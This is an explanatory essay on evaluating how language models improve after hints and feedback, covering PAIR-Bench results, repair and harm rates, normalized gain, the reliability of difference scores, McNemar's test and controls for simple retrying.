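### What PAIR-Bench found

The eight models tested are mostly small or inexpensive ones, and newer models have since overtaken them. All columns except the last two are percentages:

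| Model under test | First-attempt score | Post-hint score | Targeted repair | Broader repair | Gain in points | Hint efficiency (0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 65.68 | 99.31 | 71.59 | 10.19 | 33.63 | 4.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 53.18 | 95.45 | 59.00 | 10.97 | 42.27 | 3.76 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 35.90 | 90.90 | 55.89 | 8.42 | 55.00 | 3.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.77 | 85.45 | 56.14 | 7.14 | 55.68 | 3.80 |
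| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.72 | 85.90 | 53.50 | 7.59 | 58.18 | 3.21 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 22.95 | 85.90 | 49.71 | 10.29 | 62.95 | 3.29 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 13.40 | 79.77 | 49.31 | 8.05 | 66.37 | 3.02 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.22 | 72.04 | 42.56 | 7.84 | 61.82 | 2.76 |

The gains on PAIR-Bench are far larger than in the interviews of Rontogiannis and colleagues, but the set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison. PAIR-Bench stops once a program passes every test, so its gains cannot be negative. Scores also rose in a comparison run without hints, though by less.

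The models rank very differently on gain and hint efficiency. DeepSeek V3.2 has the smallest gain and the highest efficiency, while Mistral Small has the largest gain and the second-lowest efficiency. DeepSeek fixed most programs before receiving any hints, so it had little left to gain, but it often needed only weak hints for the programs it repaired after that.

Models with similar post-hint scores can also differ in hint efficiency. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Ministral 3 scored within half a point of one another after the hint, but GPT-4o mini had an efficiency of 3.80, while the other two had 3.21 and 3.29. Someone choosing a model for users who can describe a symptom but can't read code might reasonably prefer GPT-4o mini.

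The models also differed in how much they broke. In an average revision, DeepSeek caused 1.7% of all the tests to go from passing to failing, while Gemma did this to 9.8%. In one example, Gemma made substantial progress on a program, then reduced its score to 0% in a later revision. The post-hint score leaves out much of this damage because a program only has to pass every test once.

### How far repairs spread

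Targeted repair is the share of tests in the hinted group that pass after the revision. Broader repair is the same share for the other tests that were failing. Targeted repair ranges from 43% to 72% across models, while broader repair is under 11% for every model. *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* concludes that most improvements stay within the hinted group.

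The two percentages have different denominators, though. Targeted repair divides by the tests in the hinted group, and broader repair divides by all the tests, including those that already passed. Suppose a program fails 60 of 100 tests and the hint covers 40 of those failures. If the revision fixes 30 of the 40 and 10 of the other 20, targeted repair is 75% and broader repair is only 10%, even though the model fixed half of the failures that the hint did not cover.

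The paper's repair rate allows a fairer comparison, because it counts all newly passing tests, inside and outside the hinted group, and its formula also divides by all the tests. For DeepSeek, the repair rate averages 23.91% and broader repair averages 10.19%, so about 43% of the newly passing tests were outside the hinted group. The same calculation gives between 37% and 48% for the other seven models. These percentages are approximate, because the two rates come from different sets of runs and are averages over programs. But if the formula is right, repairs spread a good deal further than the paper suggests.

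This doesn't necessarily mean the models generalised from the hints. One bug can cause failures in several groups, so fixing it would help all of them. A model may also notice other mistakes while rereading the program.

### What happens when the hint-giver is free to choose

To see what the controls achieve, PAIR-Bench also ran a version in which GPT-OSS 120B could comment on anything and reveal any amount. The starting programs, the models under test and the maximum number of turns stayed the same. Each version ran three times.

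The uncontrolled hints generally produced better programs, and in fewer turns. Llama 3.3's average final score was 90.84%, compared with 85.64% under the controlled hints, and Gemma's was 80.18%, compared with 72.18%. GPT-4o mini needed an average of 2.41 turns for the programs it fixed, compared with 3.70 under the controlled hints. This is not surprising, because the controlled version uses some of its ten turns on deliberately weak hints, while an uncontrolled hint can reveal the cause immediately.

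The uncontrolled scores also varied more between runs. The standard deviation of the final score, averaged over the eight models, was 1.46 points without the controls and 0.24 with them, or about six programs and about one program out of 440. Llama 3.3 varied by far the most without the controls, at 4.28 points, more than a third of the total across the models. Three runs are too few to measure variation precisely, but the controlled hints gave steadier results for every model and on every measure that the two versions shared.

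The rankings were also steadier with controlled hints. Kendall's τ measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For the final scores, it averaged 1.00 between runs with controlled hints and 0.857 between runs without them. Eight models form 28 pairs, so a τ of 0.857 means that two pairs changed order from one run to another.

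The paper treats the stability as a reason to prefer controlled hints, which seems right for comparing models. But stability doesn't show that the score measures an ability to refine. A developer who wants to know how well a model works with a helpful colleague may learn more from uncontrolled hints, since colleagues seldom start by withholding what they know.

### Changing the hint-giver

PAIR-Bench repeated the controlled test on three models with DeepSeek V3.2 writing the hints instead of GPT-OSS 120B. Final scores dropped from 85.90% to 75.00% for Llama 3.3, from 79.77% to 67.50% for Mistral Small, and from 95.45% to 92.04% for Gemini. All three also had lower hint efficiency, which means they needed deeper hints or repaired fewer groups. The six hint levels were defined the same way in both tests, so a hint's level alone does not determine how useful it is.

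DeepSeek V3.2 was the best of the eight models at repairing programs, yet its hints helped less than GPT-OSS 120B's. A model that repairs programs well may not always write good hints. GPT-OSS 120B's hints may also have helped more because it had written the reference solutions and was explaining its own repairs.

The choice of interviewer made a similar difference in the study by Rontogiannis and colleagues. The number of hints allowed also matters. With up to fifteen hints per program and four per group, Llama 3.3 reached 94.77%. Its final score ranged from 75% to almost 95% depending on the interviewer and the hint limits, though the model itself stayed the same.

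The three models ranked in the same order in all of these settings. This is reassuring but not strong evidence, because their first-attempt scores were already far apart, at 53%, 28% and 13%. Models with closer first-attempt scores would be a harder test.

### When the form of the feedback changes the ranking

Even when the same model writes all the hints, their form can affect which models they favour. Pan and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet play a user and give four kinds of feedback: one sentence, one paragraph, suggested changes to the code, or a rewritten version of the question. One of their problems is to work out how long an airline passenger must wait for lunch. The one-sentence feedback is that the program serves the seats in the wrong order. The paragraph adds that two attendants work at the same time and suggests counting complete blocks of four rows first. The code feedback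 corrects the first line of a function, and the rewritten question states where the attendants start and how they move.

The average share of tests passed, in per cent, depended on the form of feedback and on the problem set. LiveCodeBench consists of recent programming problems, and ClassEval asks models to fill in groups of related functions:

| Problem set | Sentence | Paragraph | Code changes | Rewritten question |
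|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 27.1 | 38.1 | 42.8 | 28.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 61.1 | 65.5 | 63.1 | 18.3 |
| ClassEval | 64.2 | 67.9 | 75.9 | 69.3 |

Paragraphs and code changes worked best overall, perhaps because they are longer and can include more help. The rewritten question did badly on LiveCodeBench, helping even less than the models' own criticism. Pan and colleagues suggest that on older, popular problem sets, a model may recognise the original question from its training data once it sees a fuller version. LiveCodeBench is too recent for most of the models to have seen it in training. If they are right, some of the improvement after a hint comes from the model remembering the problem.

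The form of feedback can change how models rank, as it did for two of the weaker ones. On the harder APPS problems, Aya passed 25.9% of the tests after paragraph feedback and Gemma 7B passed 8.4%. When the feedback suggested code changes, Aya passed 23.5% and Gemma 7B passed 29.9%. This is likely because Gemma 7B could copy suggested code but could not turn a description into code. Its revisions often changed much of the program's text without changing what the program did, whereas stronger models could make small edits with large effects.

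The model Reka is a more extreme case. On ClassEval it passed 67.0% of the tests on the original problems with no feedback, 60.0% when the user rewrote the question, and only about 10% with any other form of feedback. A drop this large may well come from a problem with the format of its answers, which has little to do with understanding the advice.

The rankings kept some of their original order. Pan and colleagues measured the distance between each interactive ranking and the ordinary one on a scale where 0 means identical, 1 means reversed, and unrelated rankings would score about 0.7. With code changes, the distance was between 0.22 and 0.35. The strongest models tended to stay near the top, and most of the movement was among the weaker ones.

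Feedback can also do harm when its verdict is correct. Pan and colleagues checked whether each message correctly judged if the program worked. Most did, but code feedback was right only 77% to 79% of the time on ClassEval and LiveCodeBench. Strong models such as GPT-4o more often produced a worse program after code feedback with the right verdict than with the wrong one. A message can be right that the program is faulty and still propose a bad change, so the accuracy of its verdict is a poor measure of the hint's quality.

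Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also one of the ten models under test. Its solutions served as the reference solutions for LiveCodeBench, and the set included only problems it had solved within two tries, which may have raised its scores there. Pan and colleagues also tried GPT-4o mini as the user, and its feedback also helped more than self-criticism, but they tested this only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model under test.

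### Crossed designs

A crossed design can separate the contribution of the model from that of the hint-giver. Every hint-giver serves every model under test, on the same tasks and starting from the same saved first attempts. Averaging a model's gains over all the hint-givers shows how well it does with help in general. Averaging a hint-giver's results over all the models shows how useful its hints are. What remains shows whether particular pairs work unusually well or badly together. As a formula, the gain of model *i* with hint-giver *j* is

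$$G_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

where μ is the overall average, *a* is the effect of the model, *b* is the effect of the hint-giver and *c* is the effect of the pair.

If every model has the same hint-giver, the evaluator can't separate a model's ability to repair its output from how well the hint-giver suits it, so a model may come first because of that fit. The models' scores can't be compared at all if each one has a different hint-giver.

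PAIR-Bench's change of hint-giver amounts to a small crossed design with three models and two hint-givers. The gains, in points, were:

| Model under test | Hints by GPT-OSS 120B | Hints by DeepSeek V3.2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 42.27 | 38.86 | −3.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.18 | 47.28 | −10.90 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 66.37 | 54.10 | −12.27 |
| Average | 55.61 | 46.75 | −8.86 |

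The change of hint-giver had much the same proportional effect on all three models. The share of programs still faulty at the end rose from 4.55% to 7.96% for Gemini, from 14.10% to 25.00% for Llama and from 20.23% to 32.50% for Mistral Small, which are increases by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8. Gemini lost far fewer points than the average of 8.86, but it also had fewer unrepaired programs to begin with, so its smaller loss is little evidence that it depends less on good hints.

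A larger crossed design would include pairs in which a model gets hints from another copy of itself, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 mini did. Comparing these pairs with the rest would show whether models respond better to hints in their own style or share blind spots with their hint-giver.

The main obstacle is the number of repair sessions. If each of PAIR-Bench's eight models gave hints to all eight, there would be 64 pairs, and three runs of 440 programs for each pair would take 84,480 sessions of up to ten hints each. A compromise that needs fewer sessions is to use two or three hint-givers that differ clearly in skill, and to test every model with each of them on a sample of the programs.

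## Turning two scores into one measure of refinement

To separate the repairs in a gain from the losses, an evaluator has to compare the two attempts task by task.

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 tasks right, receives a hint on every task and revises all its answers:

| | Right after the hint | Wrong after the hint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Wrong at first | 12 | 28 | 40 |
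| Total | 69 | 31 | 100 |

The repair rate is the share of wrong first attempts that are right after revision, here 12 out of 40, or 30%. The harm rate is the share of right first attempts that are wrong after revision, here 3 out of 60, or 5%. The other 85 tasks have no effect on the gain, which is 12 − 3 = 9 points.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *B* be the first-attempt score, *R* the repair rate and *H* the harm rate, all in per cent. Out of every 100 tasks, the model fails 100 − *B* at first and repairs *R* per cent of those. It gets *B* right at first and spoils *H* per cent of those. The gain *G* in points is therefore

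$$G = \frac{(100 - B)\,R - B\,H}{100}$$

This identity comes from *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026), which treats the repair and harm rates as the two components of any change in accuracy. The identity applies to tasks that a grader marks either right or wrong. Under the interviewer test's dependency rule, the two rates would describe changes in credit, not repairs.

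Two models can have the same gain even if one repairs its failures at more than twice the rate of the other. The model in the example has *B* = 60, *R* = 30 and *H* = 5, and it gains 9 points. A model with *B* = 80, *R* = 65 and *H* = 5 repairs 13 of its 20 failures and spoils 4 of its 80 successes, so it also gains 9 points.

In the formula, harm also matters more as the first-attempt score rises. The gain is positive only if *R* is more than *B*/(100 − *B*) times *H*. The repair rate therefore has to exceed the harm rate for a model that starts at 50%, and has to be more than nine times the harm rate for one that starts at 90%. If a model that starts at 90% repairs 40% of its failures and spoils 5% of its successes, its score falls by half a percentage point.

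### Repairs and losses in practice

Hou and colleagues worked with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In their method, a small trained model takes the image and question, predicts the mistake the model under test is likely to make, and writes a warning about it. The model under test receives this hint before it answers, so it has no earlier attempt to revise. The repair and harm rates compare its answers from separate runs with and without the hint. For comparison, Hou and colleagues also tested two methods that do involve revision. In the first, the model criticises its own answer, and in the second, a stronger model from the same family criticises it.

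On A-OKVQA, a set of 1,145 multiple-choice questions, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 78.25% before self-criticism and 77.90% after. The published rates imply that it repaired 76 wrong answers and spoiled 80 right ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 91.88% both times, repairing 7 answers and spoiling 7. Revision made Haiku's answers much less stable than Gemini's, but the gain alone doesn't show this because it is close to zero for both models.

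On RealWorldQA, a set of questions that are mostly about scenes photographed from vehicles, the method with the highest repair rate lowered Haiku's score. Haiku started at 62.74%:

| Method | Repair rate (%) | Harm rate (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism from a stronger model | 49.15 | 32.23 | −1.91 |
| Hint before answering | 31.20 | 8.38 | +6.37 |
| Self-criticism | 27.35 | 14.47 | +1.11 |
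| Instruction to think step by step | 10.26 | 9.39 | −2.07 |

The stronger model's criticism led Haiku to correct almost half of its errors, but also to abandon almost a third of its right answers. Haiku may have treated any criticism as a reason to change its answer.

Neither rate is purely an effect of the hint. The instruction to think step by step contains no information about the question, yet it repaired a tenth of the errors here and about a quarter of them on A-OKVQA. Some of the losses are probably also chance. Hou and colleagues examined 40 cases in which a right answer became wrong after a hint. Most often the hint drew attention to something prominent but irrelevant in the image. In other cases it pointed to the right evidence and the model still changed its answer.

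Researchers in physics education face the same uncertainty. According to PhysPort's *Normalized gain*, a guide for physics teachers, a 2010 study found that students quite often answer a question correctly before a course and incorrectly after it. The results did not show whether these students had lost some understanding or had guessed correctly the first time. When a language model takes a multiple-choice test, a lucky first guess followed by a wrong answer also counts as harm.

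### When only failures are revised

In PAIR-Bench and the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, revision stops once an answer is right. The harm rate is therefore zero by design, whatever the model would have done to its right answers, and the formula reduces to

$$G = \frac{(100 - B)\,R}{100}$$

The choice of rule can affect the measured gain more than the choice of model. If Haiku had received the stronger model's criticism only on the RealWorldQA questions it got wrong, and had repaired the same share of them, it would have gained 18.3 points instead of losing 1.9.

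Zero harm is realistic when the user can tell which outputs are wrong. A programmer with a good set of tests can keep the old version whenever a revision fails. Someone who asks a model a legal question usually has no such check, so a gain measured only on failures overstates how much revision helps them.

### Dividing the gain by the headroom

A model that starts at 80% can gain at most 20 points, and one that starts at 60% can gain at most 40. This distance to a perfect score is the headroom. Dividing the gain by the headroom gives the normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved. If both models gain 9 points, their normalized gains are 45% and 22.5%.

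In terms of the repair and harm rates, the normalized gain in per cent is

$$\frac{100\,G}{100 - B} = R - \frac{B}{100 - B}\,H$$

When the harm rate is zero, the normalized gain equals the repair rate. Otherwise it is lower, and the deduction for harm grows with the first-attempt score.

*Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake, 1998) popularized the measure. It surveyed 62 introductory physics courses, whose 6,542 students took a test of basic mechanics before and after their course. Hake wanted to compare courses whose students began with very different levels of knowledge. The ordinary gain was unsuitable because it tended to be smaller for better-prepared classes. Its correlation with the first score was −0.49, compared with +0.02 for the normalized gain. The normalized gain averaged 23% in courses that relied on lectures and 48% in courses with a lot of discussion and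 practical activity.

Psychologists used the ratio before Hake did, in 1949, to measure what people learned from instructional films. Hake had not known about this earlier use, and acknowledges it in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort* (2001).

Later researchers disagreed about whether the normalized gain is fair to groups with different first scores. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) analysed 4,551 students in 89 courses and concluded that the normalized gain favours groups with high first scores. They compared it with Cohen's *d*, which divides the gain by the spread of the scores instead of by the headroom. Coletta and Steinert replied that the apparent bias came from a variable missing from the analysis. For instance, if students who reason well start higher and also learn more from a course, their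 normalized gains will be higher even though the measure is fair.

With language models, too, a high normalized gain for a model with a high first-attempt score could be a product of the formula, or it could mean that models that program well also repair well. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, but when the harm rate is zero, the normalized gain can still be read as the share of failures that the model repaired.

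### Scores near the ceiling and scores that fall

The normalized gain becomes unstable when the first score is close to the maximum. If a model gets 98 of 100 tasks right at first, a single repair gives it a normalized gain of 50%, and a single loss gives it −50%. If it gets all 100 right, the normalized gain is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

The real ceiling may also be lower than 100%. Suppose the ceiling in the interviewer test is 92.6%, the score of the reference solutions. A model that rises from 80% to 90% has covered 79% of the distance to that ceiling, although its normalized gain is only 50%. An evaluator who finds faulty tasks should therefore remove them before calculating the headroom.

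Falling scores cause a different problem, because the normalized gain can't exceed 100% but has no lower limit. Losing 10 points is a normalized gain of −200% if the score falls from 95% to 85%, but only −20% if it falls from 50% to 40%. A single large negative value can dominate an average over several models.

*Normalized change* (Marx and Cummings, 2007) proposes dividing a gain by the largest possible gain and a loss by the largest possible loss. The two drops then become −10.5% and −20%, and no value can fall below −100%. This works better for averages, but it still combines repairs and losses in one number.

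Dellwo (2010), in *Course assessment using multi-stage pre/post testing and the components of normalized change*, keeps the two parts separate. Dellwo tested 125 calculus students on 24 questions before teaching and then twice more. By the first later test, the students had corrected 60% of their original mistakes and lost 14% of their original right answers. By the second, they had corrected 81% and lost 8%. Both figures had improved, so Dellwo could say that the longer period of teaching was more effective without deciding how many corrected mistakes make up for a lost right answer.

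When one course produces more corrections and another produces fewer losses, Dellwo calls them "not comparable". That seems too strict for someone who has to choose a model, but the choice does then depend on how much a lost answer matters. On RealWorldQA, a user who already knows that an answer is wrong would do best to give Haiku the stronger model's criticism, while one who doesn't know would do better with the hint.

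### How Mistral Small and DeepSeek V3.2 change places

On PAIR-Bench, Mistral Small had the largest gain and DeepSeek V3.2 the smallest, but DeepSeek repaired 98% of the programs it had failed, while Mistral Small repaired about 77%. DeepSeek's score before the hint left room for a gain of only 34.32 points, barely half of Mistral Small's.

The percentages in *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* can be converted back into numbers of programs, because every model worked on the same 440. The repair rate here is the share of failed programs that a model eventually fixed, which differs from the paper's own measure of that name:

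| Model under test | Programs failed at first | Programs later fixed | Repair rate (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 151 | 148 | 98.0 | 33.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 206 | 186 | 90.3 | 42.27 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 282 | 242 | 85.8 | 55.00 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 339 | 277 | 81.7 | 62.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 318 | 256 | 80.5 | 58.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 309 | 245 | 79.3 | 55.68 |
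| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 381 | 292 | 76.6 | 66.37 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 395 | 272 | 68.9 | 61.82 |

The three models with the highest repair rates have the three smallest gains. Across all eight models, the correlation between the first-attempt score and the gain is −0.97, so the gains can be predicted quite accurately from the first-attempt scores alone. On this benchmark, the gain mostly measures how much each model got wrong at the start. The repair rate rises with the first-attempt score, with a correlation of +0.96.

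The repair rates are not perfectly comparable either, because each model had a different set of programs to repair. Most of DeepSeek's 151 failures were probably harder programs, while Mistral Small's 381 must have included many easier ones. If so, the difference between 98% and 77% understates DeepSeek's advantage. An evaluator could check this by comparing the models only on the programs that both failed at first.

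Partial credit makes the difference look smaller. PAIR-Bench also reports "gap closure", a normalized gain calculated for each program from the share of tests passed by the best version the model produced. Mistral Small averages 87.92% on this measure and DeepSeek 98.80%. Mistral Small often came close to a correct program without finishing it, which may help a programmer who can complete the work but not someone who needs a working program.

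A ranking should come with the formula used to produce it. The paper ranks the models by "net gain" without defining the term, and puts Gemini first. Neither the gain nor the normalized gain gives that order.

### What happens to gains as first-attempt scores rise

Hou and colleagues checked whether hints help strong models less because these models have fewer errors left to fix or because they fix a smaller share of their errors. Across 17 combinations of model and benchmark, gains were smaller where the score without a hint was higher, with a correlation of −0.60. On average, a starting score 10 points higher went with a gain 1.9 points smaller. The four combinations that started at 85% or above gained an average of 0.98 points, compared with 6.17 points for the other thirteen.

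After Hou and colleagues divided each gain by the headroom, the correlation with the starting score was only −0.19, which could easily be due to chance. The repair rate, if anything, rose with the starting score, but the correlation of +0.41 was not statistically significant. They conclude that the gains shrink because fewer errors remain, not because the hints become less effective at correcting them.

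How much a model's score rises after a hint depends partly on its starting score. With hints, Claude 4.5 Opus repaired 37.86% of its errors on A-OKVQA and spoiled 3.07% of its right answers. On VCR, a set of questions about film scenes, Haiku repaired a smaller share of its errors (34.41%) and spoiled a larger share of its right answers (16.00%). But Haiku gained 3.34 points and Opus only 0.62, because Haiku started at 61.64% and had more errors to repair, while Opus started at 91.00%.

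The evidence is limited because the 17 combinations are not independent. Three models account for 12 of them. Chance also contributes to any correlation between a first score and a gain. If a model happens to do badly without the hint, its first score is too low and its gain is too high. Chance probably explains only a small part of the correlation here, because each test has hundreds or thousands of questions and the starting scores are spread between 61% and 92%.

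### Whether a difference between scores can be reliable

Psychologists have long distrusted differences between scores. Lee Cronbach and Lita Furby published an influential critique of them in 1970 and, as Nissen and colleagues report, advised researchers interested in gains to "frame their questions in other ways".

The objection concerns reliability, which is the share of the variation in a set of measurements that reflects real differences and not random error. Every score contains some error. Subtracting one score from another removes much of what the two have in common, such as a model's general skill at programming, but keeps the errors of both. If the scores before and after are equally reliable and equally spread out, the reliability of the difference is

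$$\rho_D = \frac{\rho - r}{1 - r}$$

where ρ is the reliability of each score and *r* is the correlation between them. Suppose each score has a reliability of 0.9, which most testers would consider good, and the correlation is 0.8. The reliability of the gain is then only 0.5, so half of the variation in gains between models is random error.

Defenders of difference scores replied that this result depends on its assumptions. Williams and Zimmerman argued in 1996 that critics had put misleading values into the standard equations, and that simple gains can be more useful than people believe. For example, the assumption that scores are equally spread before and after is often unrealistic. On PAIR-Bench, the standard deviation of the eight models' scores fell from 19 points before the hints to less than 9 after them.

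The lecture notes *Critique of Difference Scores* explain the disagreement with two cases. If nobody's real ability changes between the tests, the differences are entirely error and have no reliability. But the differences can measure change well when people's real abilities change by different amounts.

A gain can also be unreliable for ranking models and still be clearly above zero. If hints helped every model by exactly 10 points, the measured gains would differ only because of error, so ranking the models by gain would be meaningless, but the average gain would still be good evidence that hints help. *Reliability of measurement and power of significance tests based on differences* (1993) explains that reliability depends on the ratio of real differences to error, whereas the chance of detecting an effect depends on the absolute size of both. *Some comments on the relation between reliability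 and statistical power* (1989) warns against overstating this distinction, because the reliability of the two original scores still directly affects the chance of detecting a change.

Evaluators can largely deal with the objection by repeating the test, which is much easier with language models than with people. PAIR-Bench's final scores under controlled hints varied by about a quarter of a point between runs, while the gains of the eight models differed by up to 33 points. Those gains are very reliable, although the repeated runs seem to have reused the same first attempts and so leave out variation in the first scores. But a reliable gain isn't necessarily a good measure of repair, and here it measures something close to headroom.

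### Testing a gain with McNemar's test

An evaluator who has the results for each task can use McNemar's test to check whether a gain is larger than chance would explain. The test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the tasks whose result changed. If the hints make no difference and the second answer is just another try at the same task, each change is as likely to be from wrong to right as from right to wrong, like the toss of a fair coin.

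Suppose a model attempts 50 tasks before and after a hint. It gets 28 right both times and 11 wrong both times, repairs 9 and spoils 2. Its score rises from 60% to 74%, a gain of 14 points. If each of the 11 changed results were equally likely to be a repair or a spoiled answer, a split of 9 to 2 or more uneven, in either direction, would occur 6.5% of the time (in 134 of 2,048 possible sequences). By the usual 5% standard, the gain is not statistically significant.

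If the model had instead repaired 7 tasks and spoiled none, its gain would still be 14 points. But seven coin tosses all land the same way only 1.6% of the time, so this gain would be significant. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the two averages alone, so evaluators have good reason to publish the number of repairs and losses.

For larger numbers of changes, there is a convenient approximation. With *c* repairs and *b* losses, the evaluator calculates

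$$\chi^2 = \frac{(c - b)^2}{c + b}$$

and the gain is significant at the 5% level if the result is above 3.84. The rates that Hou and colleagues report for Claude 4.5 Haiku with hints on A-OKVQA correspond to 123 repairs and 54 losses. The result is 26.9, far above the threshold. For Claude 4.5 Opus, there were 39 repairs and 32 losses, and the result is 0.69, so its gain of 0.62 points could easily be chance.

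Hou and colleagues used the paired bootstrap instead. They drew a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculated the difference between the two scores. They did this 2,000 times and called a difference significant if the middle 95% of the results excluded zero. For Haiku, the result agrees with McNemar's test. The bootstrap also works with partial credit, where an answer can improve without becoming fully right.

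Both methods assume that the tasks are independent. The requirements in the interviewer test are not independent, so treating each one as separate evidence would make the gain look more certain than it is. For that test, the evaluator should resample whole programs instead.

McNemar's test is also misleading when the model revises only its failures. Every change in outcome is then a repair, and six repairs are enough for a significant result even if the hints were useless and the model succeeded by chance on another try. The evaluator can still use the test if they compare each task's final outcome with hints to its final outcome after the same number of tries without them.

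## How much of the gain comes from simply trying again

A model that solves a task half the time will solve it at least once in two tries 75% of the time, because it fails half of its first tries and solves half of those on the second. An evaluator who gives a hint between the tries will therefore see the score rise by 25 percentage points even if the hint is useless. A retry control, in which the model gets the same number of tries without a hint, shows how much of the gain comes from retrying alone.

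If the tries are independent and the model solves the task with probability *p* each time, its chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

How much a benchmark score rises from retrying alone depends on how the model's successes are spread over the tasks. Suppose two models both score 50% at first. One has a 50% chance of solving each task, while the other always solves the same half and never solves the rest. With a second try at their failures, the first model rises to 75% and the second stays at 50%. An evaluator therefore can't work out the retry gain from the first-attempt score and has to run a control in which the model retries without a hint.

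### Ruling out wrong answers

On multiple-choice questions, telling a model that its answer is wrong also rules out an option, so random guessing alone can raise the score. Suppose a model scores 40% on a set of four-option questions, and the questions it missed are then answered by guessing at random among the remaining options. The first guess is among three options, so it is right on a third of the missed questions, and the score rises to 60%. The second guess is between two options and brings the score to 80%. Only one option is left after that, so the score reaches 100%.

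In October 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues used a guesser like this as a baseline in the first version of *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Earlier studies had found that models could correct their own reasoning, but had used the right answer to decide when the model should stop revising. Huang and colleagues repeated this procedure on CommonSenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. They then replaced the model's revisions with random guesses among the remaining options. If *x* is the share of right answers before the *k*-th round of guessing, the expected share afterwards is

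$$x+\frac{1-x}{5-k}$$

| Score on CommonSenseQA (%) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 75.8 | 82.0 |
| After two rounds of revision by the model | 89.7 | 85.5 |
| After two rounds of random guessing | 87.9 | 91.0 |
| After four rounds of random guessing | 100 | 100 |

GPT-3.5 gained almost 14 points, but a guesser would have gained 12. GPT-4 did worse than the guesser. The comparison puts GPT-4 at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the guesser never repeats a rejected option, whereas GPT-4 was told to look for problems in its answer and could keep it. Still, a model could clearly gain a lot on this test without any ability to correct its reasoning. Guessing helps much less when the answer can be any number or any program, although a retry can still succeed by chance.

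### Revising only the failures

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks and gets 50 right at first. If it tries all 100 again without a hint, about 25 of the failures become successes and about 25 of the successes become failures, so the score stays at about 50%. If the evaluator keeps the 50 successes and lets the model retry only the failures, the score rises to about 75%.

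Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. Results selected for being unusually bad tend to be closer to average the next time, because they were partly due to bad luck, which is unlikely to repeat in full. On the 50 failures alone, the model's score rises from 0% to 50%, which looks like a dramatic recovery.

A hidden grader that ends the session at the first right answer protects each success from further revision and gives each failure another chance. Huang and colleagues ran the same revision procedure on school mathematics problems with and without such a grader. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both improved with it and got worse without it. GPT-3.5 started at 75.9% and, after up to two rounds of revision, reached 84.3% with the grader and 74.7% without it. GPT-4 started at 95.5% and finished at 97.5% with the grader and 89.0% without it.

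A programmer with good tests can stop at the first success, but could also use those tests to pick out a success from several tries made without hints. The control run, which retries without hints, therefore needs the same stopping rule as the run with hints.

Without a control in which the model retries with no feedback, even a statistically significant improvement is hard to interpret. *FrontierRefactor* (2026) tests whether coding agents can make existing software run faster. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra worked on 25 tasks for three rounds and received a measurement of its program's speed after each round. The number of successes rose from 4 to 10. McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of 0.031, which corresponds to six tasks going from failure to success and none going the other way. The *p*-value would be the same if those six tasks had succeeded through lucky retries. The experiment includes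 this control, and comparing the results with it gives better evidence about the feedback than comparing them with round one.

Extra tries can also raise a score when nobody can check the answers, because the evaluator can take a majority vote. Huang and colleagues had several copies of GPT-3.5 debate school mathematics problems, and compared this with a vote among independent answers. A single answer scored 76.7%, a debate using nine answers scored 83.0%, and a vote among nine answers scored 88.2%. Comparing the debate only with the single answer would miss that voting did better with the same number of answers.

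### Repairing a program or writing a new one

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compares repairing failed programs with writing new ones. A model writes one or more programs and runs them against tests. When a program fails, the model sees the error message, explains the fault and writes a repaired version. In the baseline, the model spends the same budget writing new programs from scratch.

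For GPT-4 on 300 APPS problems, whether repair beat sampling new programs depended on how the budget was split between initial programs and repairs. Ten initial programs with one repair each (up to 20 programs in all) had a pass rate 1.05 times that of 20 new programs. Two initial programs with ten repairs each (up to 22) had a pass rate 0.97 times that of 22 new programs. Repair did best when it started from a variety of programs, probably because at least one was then close to a correct solution.

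Comparing equal numbers of programs leaves out the tokens the model uses to write its explanations. Olausson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with equal total tokens and found the same general trends.

They also found that both repair and starting again succeed more often on easier tasks. A model's PAIR-Bench repair rate, calculated in the previous section, may therefore be high mainly because the tasks it failed were ones it would have solved on another try.

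The same study contains good evidence that feedback can help beyond retrying. Sixteen programmers explained the faults in 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs for each of their explanations and 25 for each of its own explanations of the same programs. The repairs passed 52.6% of the time with the programmers' explanations and 33.3% with GPT-4's. On the hardest problems, the rates were 14.67% and 3.67%. The number of tries was the same, so the explanations must have made the difference. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers'.

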